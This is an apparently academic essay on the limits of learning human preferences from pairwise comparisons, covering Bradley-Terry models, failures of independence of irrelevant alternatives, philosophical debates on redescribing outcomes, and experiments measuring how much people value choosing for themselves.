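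for any two menus $S$ and $T$ that contain both $x$ and $y$. The course Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* lists IIA among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and gives examples of how it fails in peer review. A reviewer who already has two similar papers, for instance, is less interested in a third.

Data containing only pairs can't violate IIA, since no two different pairs share both options. IIA matters once someone uses the scores to predict choices from a larger menu. People usually do this with the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. The ideal formula for a trained AI's replies has the same form, except that it also weights each reply by the original model's probability of giving it, so the odds between two replies never depend on which others were possible.

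Suppose the woman's choices from any one basket follow the logit formula with her true values for that basket. The table shows the chance that she takes a mango and the chance that each of two learners would predict from pairwise choices.

| Basket | What she does | Predicted from pairs she took from | Predicted from pairs an annotator judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mango, 1 apple | 27% | 27% | 73% |
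| 1 mango, 2 apples | 16% | 16% | 58% |
| 2 mangoes, 2 apples | 73% | 27% | 73% |

Pairwise choices sometimes show that IIA will fail. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical soft-drink market in which Coke and 7-Up split the customers evenly. When Pepsi arrives, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up keeps its 50%, because customers first decide whether they want a cola. In pairs, Pepsi beats Coke 98 to 2 although each of them ties with 7-Up, which no single set of scores allows. The woman's pairwise choices contain no such inconsistency. The log odds around the loop from mango to first apple to second apple and back sum to $-1+0+1=0$, so the Bradley-Terry model fits her pairwise choices perfectly but still mispredicts her choices from the full basket.

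IIA can also fail for a group whose members never change their minds. Suppose half of a population ranks mango first, apple second and banana third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair ties, and nobody picks apple from the full menu. In a second population, half rank apple first, mango second and banana third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair ties again, but nobody picks mango from the full menu. The two populations choose differently from the full menu, but pairwise data cannot distinguish them.

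Choices between pairs are not generally enough to predict choices from larger menus. *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2024) studies random utility models, in which each user draws a value for every option from some fixed distribution and picks the highest. It proves that, to predict choices from all menus drawn from $n$ options, a learner needs only complete information about choices from menus of up to a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$ options, and cannot in general do with less. For 10,000 options, that size is a constant multiple of 100.

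### What it takes to learn the effect of a menu

A model can drop IIA by letting an option's value depend on its company. Seshadri and colleagues write the value of $x$ on the menu $S$ as a sum, starting with a value $v(x)$ of its own and adding an effect for each other option, then for each pair of other options, and so on. Keeping only the first term gives the logit model. Their context-dependent model keeps the first two:

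$$u(x\mid S)=v(x)+\sum_{z\in S,\ z\neq x} v(x\mid z).$$

Here $v(x\mid z)$ is the change in the value of $x$ when $z$ is present. The sum can represent the woman's scruple if a mango on its own has the value $-1$, a second mango adds 2 to it, and every other effect is zero. With three mangoes, the sum is wrong. It adds 2 for each of the other two mangoes, which gives a mango the value 3. The true value is 1, because one spare mango is enough to remove the embarrassment and a second adds nothing.

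Choices from pairs alone can never determine these effects. If the same amount $t$ is added to $v(x\mid y)$ and $v(y\mid x)$, both options gain $t$ on the menu $\{x,y\}$, so the odds between them stay the same, and no other pair is affected. On the menu $\{x,y,z\}$, $x$ and $y$ both gain $t$ but $z$ gains nothing, so the odds of choosing $z$ over either of them fall.

Pairs also supply too few win rates to determine the context-dependent model. Ten options form 45 pairs, which give 45 win rates. That is enough for the logit model's 9 free parameters but not for the context-dependent model's 89. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of any single size, including pairs, cannot uniquely determine the context-dependent model's parameters. They also prove that two sizes are enough if the data cover every menu of both sizes and at least one size is neither two nor the full set.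 If the developer assumes nothing about how the menu affects choices, the data must include every possible menu.

When all the menus in the data are the same size, analysts can still fit the model, but they have to choose among versions that fit equally well. Seshadri and colleagues faced this problem with a set of photographs that people had seen only in threes, and they added a penalty that favors small effects. This is a reasonable way to make predictions, but the individual effects then partly reflect the penalty, much as a convention about averages can make the value of choosing equal zero.

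Zhang and colleagues, whose neural network allows for effects of any order, explain that even choices from many menus can't identify the effect of $z$ on $x$ alone, because choices depend only on how options compare with each other. The data can identify how much $z$ shifts the log odds between two options. For the woman, the log odds of a given mango over an apple are $-1$ in the pair and $+1$ once a second mango is added, so the shift is 2. Measuring this shift requires one menu of two options and one of three.

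People seem to depart from IIA in ordinary decisions. Seshadri and colleagues tested it on surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travel to work and to the shops, and rejected it with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. Zhang and colleagues used the same surveys to compare their own model with the logit model. On shopping trips not used for training, the logit model gave the option people chose a probability of about 18% (a geometric mean), and their model gave it 22%. For trips to work, the probabilities were 39% and 45%. The surveys cover many people, so part of the departure could come from mixed tastes, as in the two fruit-loving populations. Mixed tastes probably don't explain all of it, because the context-dependent model also predicted better than mixtures of several logit models. These are choices of transport, so they aren't direct evidence about manners. Later experiments vary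 the menu on purpose.

### Preferences about a whole rule

The mango's value depended on what else was in the basket. A preference may also depend on what happens in other decisions. A user might be glad if her assistant reserved the good seat at one dinner but dislike it if the assistant did so at every dinner.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model preferences of this kind. A decision rule $F$ assigns an outcome to every case $x$. A person has several priorities, each of which is a utility function $u_j(F)$ over whole rules, with a weight for its importance. A comparison, however, asks about one case: should the rule choose $y$ or $y'$ at $x$? For each priority the answer depends on the gap

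$$\Delta_j^F=u_j(F_{x\to y})-u_j(F_{x\to y'}),$$

where $F_{x\to y}$ is the rule $F$ with its outcome at $x$ changed to $y$. The gap may vary with $F$, that is, with what the rule does in all the other cases, and the question does not mention those. The person has to boil the possible gaps down to one number, for example by averaging them, and then weigh the priorities against each other.

If the gap is the same for every $F$, the priority is perfectly separable and no information is lost. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar score models are exactly the case in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never undecided.

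Their smallest example has two goods and two recipients. Suppose a woman is setting the rule for an assistant that assigns the one good seat at each of two dinners, and her brother and a colleague are the candidates both times. She wants them to get one seat each. A rule that does this scores 1, and one that gives both seats to the same person scores 0. Someone asks her who should have the seat at the first dinner.

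| Who has the good seat at the second dinner | Brother at the first | Colleague at the first | Gap in favor of her brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Colleague | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The two gaps cancel, and they cancel again when someone asks about the second dinner. She therefore looks indifferent on both questions, although she cares a good deal about the result. Flanigan and Si show that proportionality, the wish that each group get a set share, cancels in the same way here if the target shares are equal.

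Suppose she also has a second, weaker priority, favoring her family, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for sharing. The family score is the fraction of good seats that go to her brother. Only the family priority affects her answers, so she leans slightly towards her brother both times. The learner models her as a rather noisy person who cares about family, so it gives her brother both seats. By her own weights, that rule scores 0.10, while one seat each scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no other method can fix this using the same questions. When a priority cancels in every comparison, its weight could be anything from zero to just below one, and only the apparent noise in the answers would change.

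Partial cancellation can mislead a learner in another way. Suppose fairness is her only concern, and she thinks her brother should have 60% of the good seats. With two dinners, one seat each is as close as she can get. Their measure penalizes squared distances from the target shares, so one seat each scores −0.02, both seats for her brother −0.32, and both for the colleague −0.72. Averaged over the two possibilities for the other dinner, giving her brother the seat scores 0.20 higher than giving it to the colleague, so she leans towards him each time. A learner that treats the dinners separately fits her answers perfectly but gives him both seats.

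How damaging this is depends on how people fill in what the question leaves out. The proof of complete cancellation assumes that the person treats every possible rule for the other cases alike, including rules nobody would propose. Someone who takes it for granted that the colleague will get the other seat would firmly answer "my brother". Her wish to share would then affect her answer, though a learner would probably mistake it for favoritism. The problem also comes more from the question's narrowness than from its offering two options. If the question stated who has the seat at the other dinner, or asked her to compare two complete seating plans, a single pairwise comparison would reveal what she wants.

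Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to learn the weights of those priorities. This should help where priorities only partly cancel, since a learner with the information that she cares about proportions could correctly interpret her lean towards her brother. It would not recover the weight of a priority that cancels completely.

### Forced answers and inner conflict

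Even when every priority is separable, a person may be unable to decide between two of them. Flanigan and Si's model keeps a separate tally of the evidence for each option, which lets it distinguish two reasons for hesitating. If both tallies are low, the person is indifferent, as she might be about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are high and close together, she is conflicted, as when she must choose between her mother and a thousand strangers. A forced comparison records either state as a vote for one option.

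Hesitation seems common when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people decided who should receive a kidney. People in 18 of the interviews showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

A simulation estimated the loss from forcing people to answer when they are undecided. The simulated people chose among five candidates described by five features. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model, which the simulated people followed when they had a clear view. When they were undecided, they answered in one of three ways. The losses below are shares of the gap in value between the best and worst candidates, first for typical decisions and then for the single decision where the learned rule does the most harm.

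| How the person settles an undecided case | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Although the learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, the average decision was barely worse. That is reassuring for a developer who wants decent choices most of the time, but less so for anyone who worries about rare cases or wants to read the weights as what the person values. Bias did more harm than noise on average because favoring people like oneself pushes the weights the same way every time, while random choices push them in no particular direction.

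Besides avoiding these errors, letting people say they are undecided made the learned weights more accurate. After 100 questions at an intermediate level of indecision, the error in the weights (on a scale from 0 to 2) was 0.014 for a learner that used such reports. It was 0.16 for a learner that received forced answers, even though those answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and 0.34 for one that discarded the undecided cases. A report of indecision is informative because it shows that the person is near the point where her priorities balance. Learning was almost equally fast whether she called it conflict or indifference.

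Those gains come from simulations in which people report their indecision accurately and the learner picks the most informative questions it can. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking, and that the benefit may shrink when the questions are chosen at random.

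## Whether the chooser can be written into the outcome

The woman's choices from different baskets look inconsistent only if "a mango" means the same option every time, and a defender of comparison learning can object that it doesn't. Taking the last mango is different from taking one of two, and both are different from being handed one. If developers described each option in full, including who chose it and what was left in the basket, every description could have its own score and the Bradley-Terry model could still be used. Sen's account of the garden party lends some support to this reply, because he holds that the guest ranks comprehensive outcomes and picks the one she considers best.

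The reply rests on three premises:

1. Every preference that depends on the chooser is a preference between comprehensive outcomes.
2. A person can compare such outcomes with each other.
3. Her answers about described choosers match what she wants when the choice is real.

If all three are true, the failures so far come from descriptions with too little detail, and developers can fix them by writing better questions. Pairwise comparisons could then capture even the value of choosing, which cancels out when both options have the same chooser.

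### Cakes, rules and constraints

Sen discusses a case from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch in which redescribing the outcomes works well. After dinner, Frisch's wife offers him a tray with two different cakes and asks him to help himself. He knows which cake he would enjoy more, but he wants to find out which one she would prefer so that he can take the other. Someone who recorded only the cake he took could get his tastes wrong. Recording what both of them eat solves the problem. He is then comparing "cake A for him and cake B for her" with the reverse, which is an ordinary comparison, and his answer would presumably be the same if a waiter were serving.

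Frisch's case is easy because only the culmination outcome needed a longer description. Sen is more doubtful about redescribing the options for people who follow a rule, such as never taking the largest slice on offer. The same slice can be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another, so its description has to mention the other slices. But once every description includes the menu, no option appears on two menus, so there are no choices to compare under Property $\alpha$ and nobody can violate it. Sen warns that redescription can preserve the consistency axioms in this way, by removing their content.

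In the sixth section of the same article, Sen also questions whether such a rule is a preference at all. A person who imposes constraints on herself first removes from a menu $S$ whatever she regards as off limits, leaving a permissible set $K(S)$, and then picks what she likes best from that set by an ordinary ranking $R$. Her liking for mangoes never changes, but she doesn't consider taking the last one.

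An observer can always rewrite the constraint as a preference. For each menu, the observer ranks everything impermissible below everything permissible and otherwise keeps the order given by $R$. A person who maximized this "as if" preference would make the same choices as a person who followed the constraint. Sen accepts the formal equivalence but thinks explaining a person's behaviour by a constraint still differs from explaining it by a preference.

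The last mango is worth −1 to the embarrassed woman, so she would take it if the only alternative were an apple so bruised that it was worth −3. A woman with a strict rule against taking the last mango would eat the apple. If she never takes the last mango, widening the gap between the apple's score and the mango's always reduces the training penalty a little further, so the gap keeps growing until something unrelated to her preferences, such as the length of training, stops it.

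If an investigator asks whether she prefers "the last mango, which I take" or "the apple, which I take", she may not know whether to name the mango, which she would enjoy more, or the apple, which she would in fact take. The first premise is true in the limited sense that some ranking of full descriptions will reproduce her choices, but that ranking may not separate what she likes from what she permits herself. An assistant that knew both separately could work out that she would be glad if her host gave her a mango, but it could not work this out from only the combined ranking for her own choices.

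### Which differences deserve their own outcome

Sen's warning raises the question of where redescription should stop. The philosopher John Broome built an argument on this question in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, in Broome's sense, holds that no single preference is irrational, however odd. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Broome argues that the moderate position is untenable, because redescription can make any combination look consistent.

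In his example, a man called Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences are circular. They become a consistent ranking if "home" is split into two outcomes, with home instead of Rome at the top and home instead of mountaineering at the bottom.

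That seems fair to Maurice, but redescribing the outcomes can make any cycle of preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor named Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about certain stocks when they appear next to certain others. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes his preferences consistent.

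Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. One could instead keep the finer outcomes and require people to be indifferent between any two that don't differ by a justifier. As Filipović reads Broome, this comes to much the same thing. On this principle, being led to the good chair and dashing for it are different outcomes, because it is reasonable to care which happens. Being led there by a host in a blue shirt is probably the same outcome as being led there by a host in a green one.

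It is hard to decide what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would spend the evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether this feeling justifies a separate outcome, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse, but that seems to depend on whether he may reasonably count it. Broome's readers disagree even about the original story. Filipović takes the principle to allow Maurice's distinction, provided that staying at home really would be cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes it to imply that his two ways of staying at home are the same outcome.

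A developer who adopted the principle would have to build a lot into the data format, because they would need to decide which concerns about choosers are reasonable before collecting any data. If a user disliked having software pick her seat but could give no reason, the developer might record nothing. But Herb is less of a problem for a developer than for a philosopher. A theory of rationality may have failed if it can't fault him, but an assistant can still do its job by correctly predicting what he will buy.

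Mamou thinks decision theory should not settle what belongs in an outcome. It starts from a description of the problem that already includes everything the person cares about, and a separate theory should explain how to reach that description. Filipović replies that this doesn't exclude Herb, who cares very much about which stocks appear together, and suggests keeping the coarser outcomes and accepting that transitivity is required only in some domains. In preference learning, whoever designs the annotation form decides what the description includes, usually without a theory of how to do so.

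### Options in contexts

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, keep the options the same across contexts and attach properties to pairs of an option and a context. A mango is the same option whatever else is in the basket. Some properties belong to the option, such as being big. Others belong to the context, such as the presence of chocolate-covered fruit in the basket, and some relate the two, such as not being the last fruit of its kind. The chooser ranks bundles of the properties that matter to her.

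Polite Pauline, one of the paper's characters, cares first about not taking the last fruit of any kind, and second about size. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks "small and polite" above "big and impolite". A single ranking of six bundles (three sizes, each polite or impolite) explains her choices from every basket.

Dietrich and List consider the objection that one might as well define the options as these bundles. They answer that the modeller doesn't know in advance which properties matter to the person and has to infer them from her choices. They add that a slice of cake can be the largest in one context and the second largest in another, and that calling these two different slices loses the sense in which they are the same slice. A learner also needs to recognize the same option across contexts, so that what the person does with one basket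 can count as evidence about another.

Like Sen's axioms, Dietrich and List's framework can easily be made to fit any pattern of choice. They show that this happens if "being this option in this context" counts as a property. They therefore ask modellers to admit only properties that could plausibly make a psychological difference. This moves Broome's problem from outcomes to properties, but it is some progress, because many patterns of choice would refute a model that admits only size, chocolate and politeness.

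Choices may still fail to reveal which properties matter. In the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, in a place that serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A model in which she cares only about the colour of the cup would predict all her choices correctly. Data in which hosts always hand out mangoes and guests always help themselves to apples would leave the same ambiguity. Dietrich and List suggest preferring simpler explanations and consulting what people say about their reasons. This helps, but Schwarz complains that they never give an informative account of what makes a property matter.

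Choosers pose a further difficulty for this framework that menus do not, because it explains what a person chooses, and she is the one choosing in each of its contexts. A context may include features beyond the menu, such as background music or a default option, but adding "the host is choosing" would leave her with no choice for the framework to explain.

### Comparing outcomes that nobody can offer

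Suppose the woman faces a real choice between "the mango, chosen by someone else" and "the apple, chosen by me". If she picks the mango, its description becomes incomplete, because she has now chosen it herself.

Maurice has a similar problem. He can choose between home and Rome, or between home and the mountains. He cannot choose between "home when the alternative is Rome" and mountaineering, because then the alternative would be mountaineering. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two options, and non-practical if not. Filipović credits the philosopher James Dreier, who replied to Broome in 1996, with using non-practical preferences to test whether someone like Maurice is consistent. If Maurice prefers home to Rome and Rome to the mountains, he should prefer home without the cowardice to the mountains, and he can find out whether he does by imagining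 the choice.

Critics doubt that this test separates reasonable people from unreasonable ones. Mamou invents Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences as Maurice for a different reason. Going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She would rather ski than stay at home in any circumstances, so she fails the test Maurice passes, but she seems no less reasonable. Mamou notes that testing every relation between the options instead would require people to make even more comparisons. Filipović objects that Herb could easily have whatever non-practical preferences the test demands.

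For preference learning, it matters more that people have such preferences and can report them. Filipović is willing to grant this, and points out that Leonard Savage's decision theory already uses acts that lead to the same outcome in every state of the world, even though people can rarely choose such acts. An annotator can answer a comparison across choosers, so the second premise holds for answers to questions, but it fails for choices with real consequences. Nobody can therefore check her answers simply by watching what she picks.

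The woman can really take the apple or leave the decision to her host, but delegating doesn't solve the problem if she knows that the host will give her the mango. She is then in Norma's position, because she has picked "the mango, chosen by the host because I left it to the host". This is a third outcome, and she may value it less than an unprompted gift.

If she doesn't know what the host will do, she bears less responsibility for the result, but her decision also depends on her guess. Suppose she neither likes nor dislikes delegating or choosing in itself, and a gift is worth 1 to her if it is the mango and 0 if it is the apple. If she thinks the two equally likely, delegating is worth 0.5 and taking the apple herself is worth 0, so under the logistic formula she delegates 62% of the time. If she is 90% sure of the mango, she delegates 71% of the time. An observer who didn't know her guess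 could mistake the increase for a stronger dislike of choosing.

It also doesn't help to tell her that her answer will count only one time in a hundred and that the host will otherwise decide without consulting her. Her answer affects the outcome only when it counts, and in that case she has chosen. If she thinks this through, she will answer as though the choice were certain to be hers.

An assistant that she sets up is an easier case. She can choose between booking a seat herself and having the assistant book it, and if she picks the assistant, the outcome she gets is "chosen by an assistant I put in charge". Such comparisons are practical, but they don't show what she would think of software that acted for her without her arranging it.

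### From described choosers to real ones

Since choices can check only some of the answers, much depends on the third premise. For outcomes the woman chooses herself, the evidence would be fairly simple to collect. Researchers would describe a basket to people, record their answers, and later put the same people in front of the real basket. They would need to compare each person's answers with that person's real choices, because opposite errors cancel in a group average. They would also need to know how consistent real choices are. The woman with the last mango repeats her choice only 61% of the time, so her answers and real choices could agree only 61% of the time even if the underlying odds were identical.

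The change from one chooser to another matters more than either answer alone. In the running example, the mango's true advantage is +1 when someone else chooses and −1 when she does, a shift of −2. If her answers to descriptions implied +1.5 and −0.5, they would overstate her liking for mangoes but give the correct shift. If they implied +0.2 and −0.2, they would rank the fruits correctly for both choosers but understate the effect of the chooser by a factor of five. A study that only counted correct rankings would score both sets of answers the same.

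When someone else chooses the outcome, none of the guest's later decisions can serve as a check. The host might hand her the mango and offer to swap it for an apple, but keeping the mango would then be her own decision. Researchers could instead assign the chooser and the fruit at random, ask people afterwards how pleased they were, and compare their replies with forecasts that others had made on paper about the same situations. This comparison would still rely on what people report, both about their experience and in their forecasts.

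Writing the chooser into the outcome might work for some people but not others. A guest who thinks it wrong to take the best seat will probably say so on paper too, but a guest who avoids it because she dislikes the looks people give her has to predict how unpleasant they will be. Guests may also avoid the seat out of convention or concern for their reputation. These reasons depend on who is watching and who is choosing, so a convincing study would vary the audience and the kind of delegate as well as the chooser.

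### What full descriptions cost a learner

Even if all three premises hold, the developer still has to collect the comparisons. Consider an example with ten options and four possible choosers: the person herself, another person, a coin and an AI. Each option appears on $2^9=512$ menus, counting the menu on which it is alone, so there are $10\cdot 4\cdot 512=20{,}480$ combinations of option, chooser and menu. In general, $n$ options and $m$ choosers give $n\cdot m\cdot 2^{\,n-1}$ combinations.

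| What each description includes | Cases to score | Possible pairs of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The option | 10 | 45 |
| The option and the chooser | 40 | 780 |
| The option, the chooser and the menu | 20,480 | About 210 million |

With twenty options, the number of cases in the last row rises to about 42 million. Each further yes-or-no detail, such as whether anyone is watching, doubles the number of cases. The developer doesn't need to ask about every pair, because the Bradley-Terry model can link scores through a chain of comparisons. But a chain through 20,480 cases needs at least 20,479 different comparisons, with enough answers to each to estimate the odds. The number is this large mainly because of the menus, and adding only the chooser would be manageable.

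Many links in that chain would also have to be non-practical comparisons, such as a mango from one basket against an apple from another. Suppose the developer instead uses only ordinary choices between two of the ten options, with a single chooser. If each option's description includes the menu, the 45 pairs contain 90 distinct descriptions, and each appears in exactly one comparison. The model then has a separate score difference for each of the 45 win rates, so it fits any data perfectly but can't predict the win rate for a pair missing from the data. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has only 9 free parameters for the same 45 win rates. It may well be wrong, but if it is right, the win rates from 9 well-chosen comparisons predict the other 36.

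Dietrich and List prove the equivalent result for choices from menus of any size. Once each option includes its context, any behaviour can be explained by some preference relation. *On the Individuation of Choice Options* (Fumagalli 2020) lists related worries philosophers have raised about redescribing options, including that doing so makes decision theory trivial or unfalsifiable and demands too much of the theorist.

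In practice, a reward model built from a language model would probably generalize between descriptions that share most of their words, such as "the last mango, which I took" and "the last pear, which I took." But the consistency axioms no longer give any reason to expect it to generalize correctly. That depends on which features of the wording the network came to rely on, and the example of the red and blue cups shows how easily data can fail to determine this.

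A developer could instead choose the features deliberately. Suppose a fruit's value depends on its kind, on who chose it, and on whether it is the last of its kind. The penalty for taking the last one varies with the chooser but not with the fruit. For ten kinds of fruit and four choosers, this model needs only 16 numbers to cover every basket, however large. But it is wrong about the woman, because it gives the last apple the same penalty as the last mango, and she minds about mangoes in particular. Giving each fruit its own penalty for each chooser fixes this and raises the count to 52, which is still manageable. To make that fix, though, the developer has to know that the penalty depends on the fruit.

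Preferences are harder to predict when the chooser is new. Dietrich and List define three ways to predict choices in contexts nobody has observed, from cautious to "courageous", and prove when each is accurate. The courageous method requires that the same features of the context determine what the person cares about in new contexts as in observed ones. Suppose the woman and her host appear as choosers in the data, but an AI assistant never does. One model has the feature "she chose it herself", and another has the feature "another person chose it". Both fit the data equally well, because every observed choice was either hers or another person's. If an AI assistant then reserves the last mango for her, the first model predicts that she will be as pleased as if her host had insisted, while the second predicts that she will be as embarrassed as if she had taken it herself.

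## Experiments in which people pay to choose for themselves

Whether to make a decision yourself or leave it to a delegate is one of the few comparisons across choosers that people can face in real life. Economists have given people this choice in experiments, with money at stake, for more than a decade. The experiments differ mainly in how they remove the instrumental benefit of keeping a decision, which is the better result people usually expect from making it themselves.

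### A project to keep or hand over

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) uses a game with two players, a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a risky project and can keep that right or give it to the agent. Whoever holds the right then chooses between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. That player also chooses and pays for an effort level between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

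Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux repeated the experiment in France and Japan and reported its payoffs in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020). In the first of ten games, a successful project pays the principal 220 points in her favored version and 190 in the agent's, and a failed one pays her 100. An effort of $E$ costs $0.01E^2$ points. A principal who cares only about her average earnings would choose an effort of 60 and earn 136 points on average. If the agent runs his own favored version, she pays nothing for effort and earns an average of 100 points plus 0.9 for each unit of his effort, so she would also earn 136 if his effort were 40.

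The principal then names the lowest effort at which she would hand over the right, without knowing what effort the agent has chosen. If his effort reaches her minimum, he gets the right; otherwise she keeps it. Misstating her minimum can only hurt her, because she will keep some projects she would rather delegate if she sets it too high, and delegate some she would rather keep if she sets it too low. Her minimum should therefore be the effort at which she values keeping and delegating equally. A principal who names 40 cares only about the earnings, while one who names 65 treats 158.5 points from the agent's decision as no better than 136 from her own, a premium of about 17%.

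This arithmetic assumes that she doesn't mind risk, and most people do. So in a second part, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's answers into pairs of lotteries without telling her. One lottery in each pair had the same prizes and chances as keeping the right at the effort she had chosen. The other matched what she would have faced if the agent had exactly met her minimum. Both also paid another participant what the agent would have earned, so any concern for his earnings was present in both parts. For every lottery, she stated the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place. If she had cared only about payoffs in the game, she should value the two lotteries in each pair equally.

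On average, participants valued the lottery that matched delegation 16.7% more highly than the one that matched keeping control. So in the game they had demanded better terms for delegating than the payoffs justified, and the difference estimates how much they would give up to keep the decision. This difference was larger in the games with double stakes. It was also larger when the two players' interests were more closely aligned, which would be surprising if the principals were mainly protecting themselves against an agent with different interests.

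One rival explanation is an illusion of control. A principal may feel that a project is more likely to succeed if she sets the effort herself, even though the effort level is the probability of success. She would then require too much effort from the agent in the game but value the lotteries normally, which is also what she would do if she enjoyed deciding. Ferreira and colleagues thought this explanation plausible enough to measure the illusion with a separate task.

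Where skill matters, people may also keep control because they are overconfident. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) gave people a simple choice task with money to win or lose and let them delegate it. Participants kept control more often than they should have if they had wanted only the money. The researchers had asked them how well they expected to choose, and the effect remained after accounting for those beliefs. It appeared with losses as well as gains, and participants seemed to know that they were giving up money, which makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a mistake.

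### Two lotteries worth the same

Freundt and colleagues took a more direct approach. In the first half of their experiment, they found two lotteries that each participant valued equally. In the second half, they measured how much the participant would pay to choose between them.

Lottery A never changes. It pays 1,600 points with a chance of 75% and 600 otherwise, which averages 1,350. Lottery B pays $X$ or 600 with equal chances, and the researchers vary $X$ between 1,890 and 2,840. Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent when $X$ is 2,100. Each participant makes ten choices between A and some version of B, and a model with two parameters summarises the answers:

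$$u(w)=\frac{w^{1-r}}{1-r},\qquad P(A)=\sigma\big(\mu\,[U(A)-U(B)]\big).$$

Here $u(w)$ is the utility of winning $w$ points, $U$ is a lottery's average utility, $r$ measures dislike of risk, and $\mu$ measures how consistently the person follows her own utility. For example, someone with $r=0.5$ finds A and B equally good when $X$ is about 2,280.

The second equation is the Bradley-Terry model, with $\mu U$ as the score. The experiment fits it using a curve and ten comparisons from one person, where a developer would use a neural network and hundreds of thousands of comparisons. It also selects its questions more efficiently than most developers do. According to Freundt, Herz and Kopp's *Online Appendix* (2026), the computer starts with 96 possible values of $r$ and 13 of $\mu$, all equally likely, updates their probabilities after each answer, and usually selects the next pair of lotteries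 that should be most informative. In the fifth and tenth rounds it uses a different value of $X$, because participants could otherwise notice the questions converging on a single number.

The participant is the chooser in every one of these comparisons, so her answers can't be used to measure how much she values choosing, and Freundt and colleagues set that value to zero when fitting the model. The fitted utility is the same for A and the matched version of B, so the model predicts that she will delegate the choice between them if she has to pay anything to keep it, and keep it if she is offered any bonus for doing so.

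### What people paid

Participants next learned that one of the two matched lotteries would determine their earnings, and that either they or another participant would pick it. The other participant received a fixed payment whichever lottery they picked. Ten more questions followed, each with two possible answers, "I choose" and "I delegate". Choosing carried a price between −600 and 600 points, where a negative price was a bonus. Freundt and colleagues left out a price of exactly zero, because people who didn't care would have had to break a tie. They fitted the answers with another logistic curve,

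$$P(\text{choose})=\sigma\big(\gamma\,(d-p)\big),$$

in which $p$ is the price, $\gamma$ is the person's consistency in this part and $d$ is the highest price she would pay. The table gives the results, with two variations on the main experiment.

| | Participants | Average $d$, in points | Would pay to choose | Zero | Would pay to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, another person as delegate | 1,422 | 67 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
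| The most consistent of these | 696 | 76 | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Students in a laboratory, another person as delegate | 123 | 43 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |
| Online, a coin as delegate | 195 | 33 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% |

The fitted utility made correct predictions for fewer than one in five of the online participants, even though it had just been fitted to the same people's choices on nearly the same screen. This figure slightly overstates its accuracy because prices moved in steps of 10, so a person who would have paid 5 points counts as unwilling to pay anything.

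The questions about price are also pairwise comparisons. Ten comparisons between lotteries could not show that a participant cared about choosing, but ten comparisons between options with different choosers, in the same format and with the same statistical model, gave an estimate of how much she cared. This is good evidence that comparisons can capture the value of choosing when the data include such pairs, at least for a person who faces those pairs herself and pays for her answers.

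The average of 67 points is 5.0% of lottery A's average payoff, but hardly anyone is close to it. The median is 12 points, or less than 1%. People who would pay to choose would pay 184 points on average, or 14%, while those who would pay to delegate would pay 119, or 9%. If an organiser had to decide who makes these choices, letting everyone choose would be worth 67 points more per person than delegating for everyone. Asking each person and following the answer would add another 32 points, because it also relieves the people who would rather not choose. An organiser who relied on a single average score would get only the first gain.

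### Whether the lotteries were really equal

These results depend on the first half of the experiment having found two lotteries that each participant valued equally. A participant who preferred one of them could have kept the choice just to get that lottery. Freundt and colleagues excluded 370 people whose answers gave no usable point of indifference, for instance because they had always taken the same lottery. For each remaining participant, they calculated the range of $X$ in which the true indifference point could lie. Assuming every value in that range was equally likely, the value they had used was off by an average of 25 points for the median participant.

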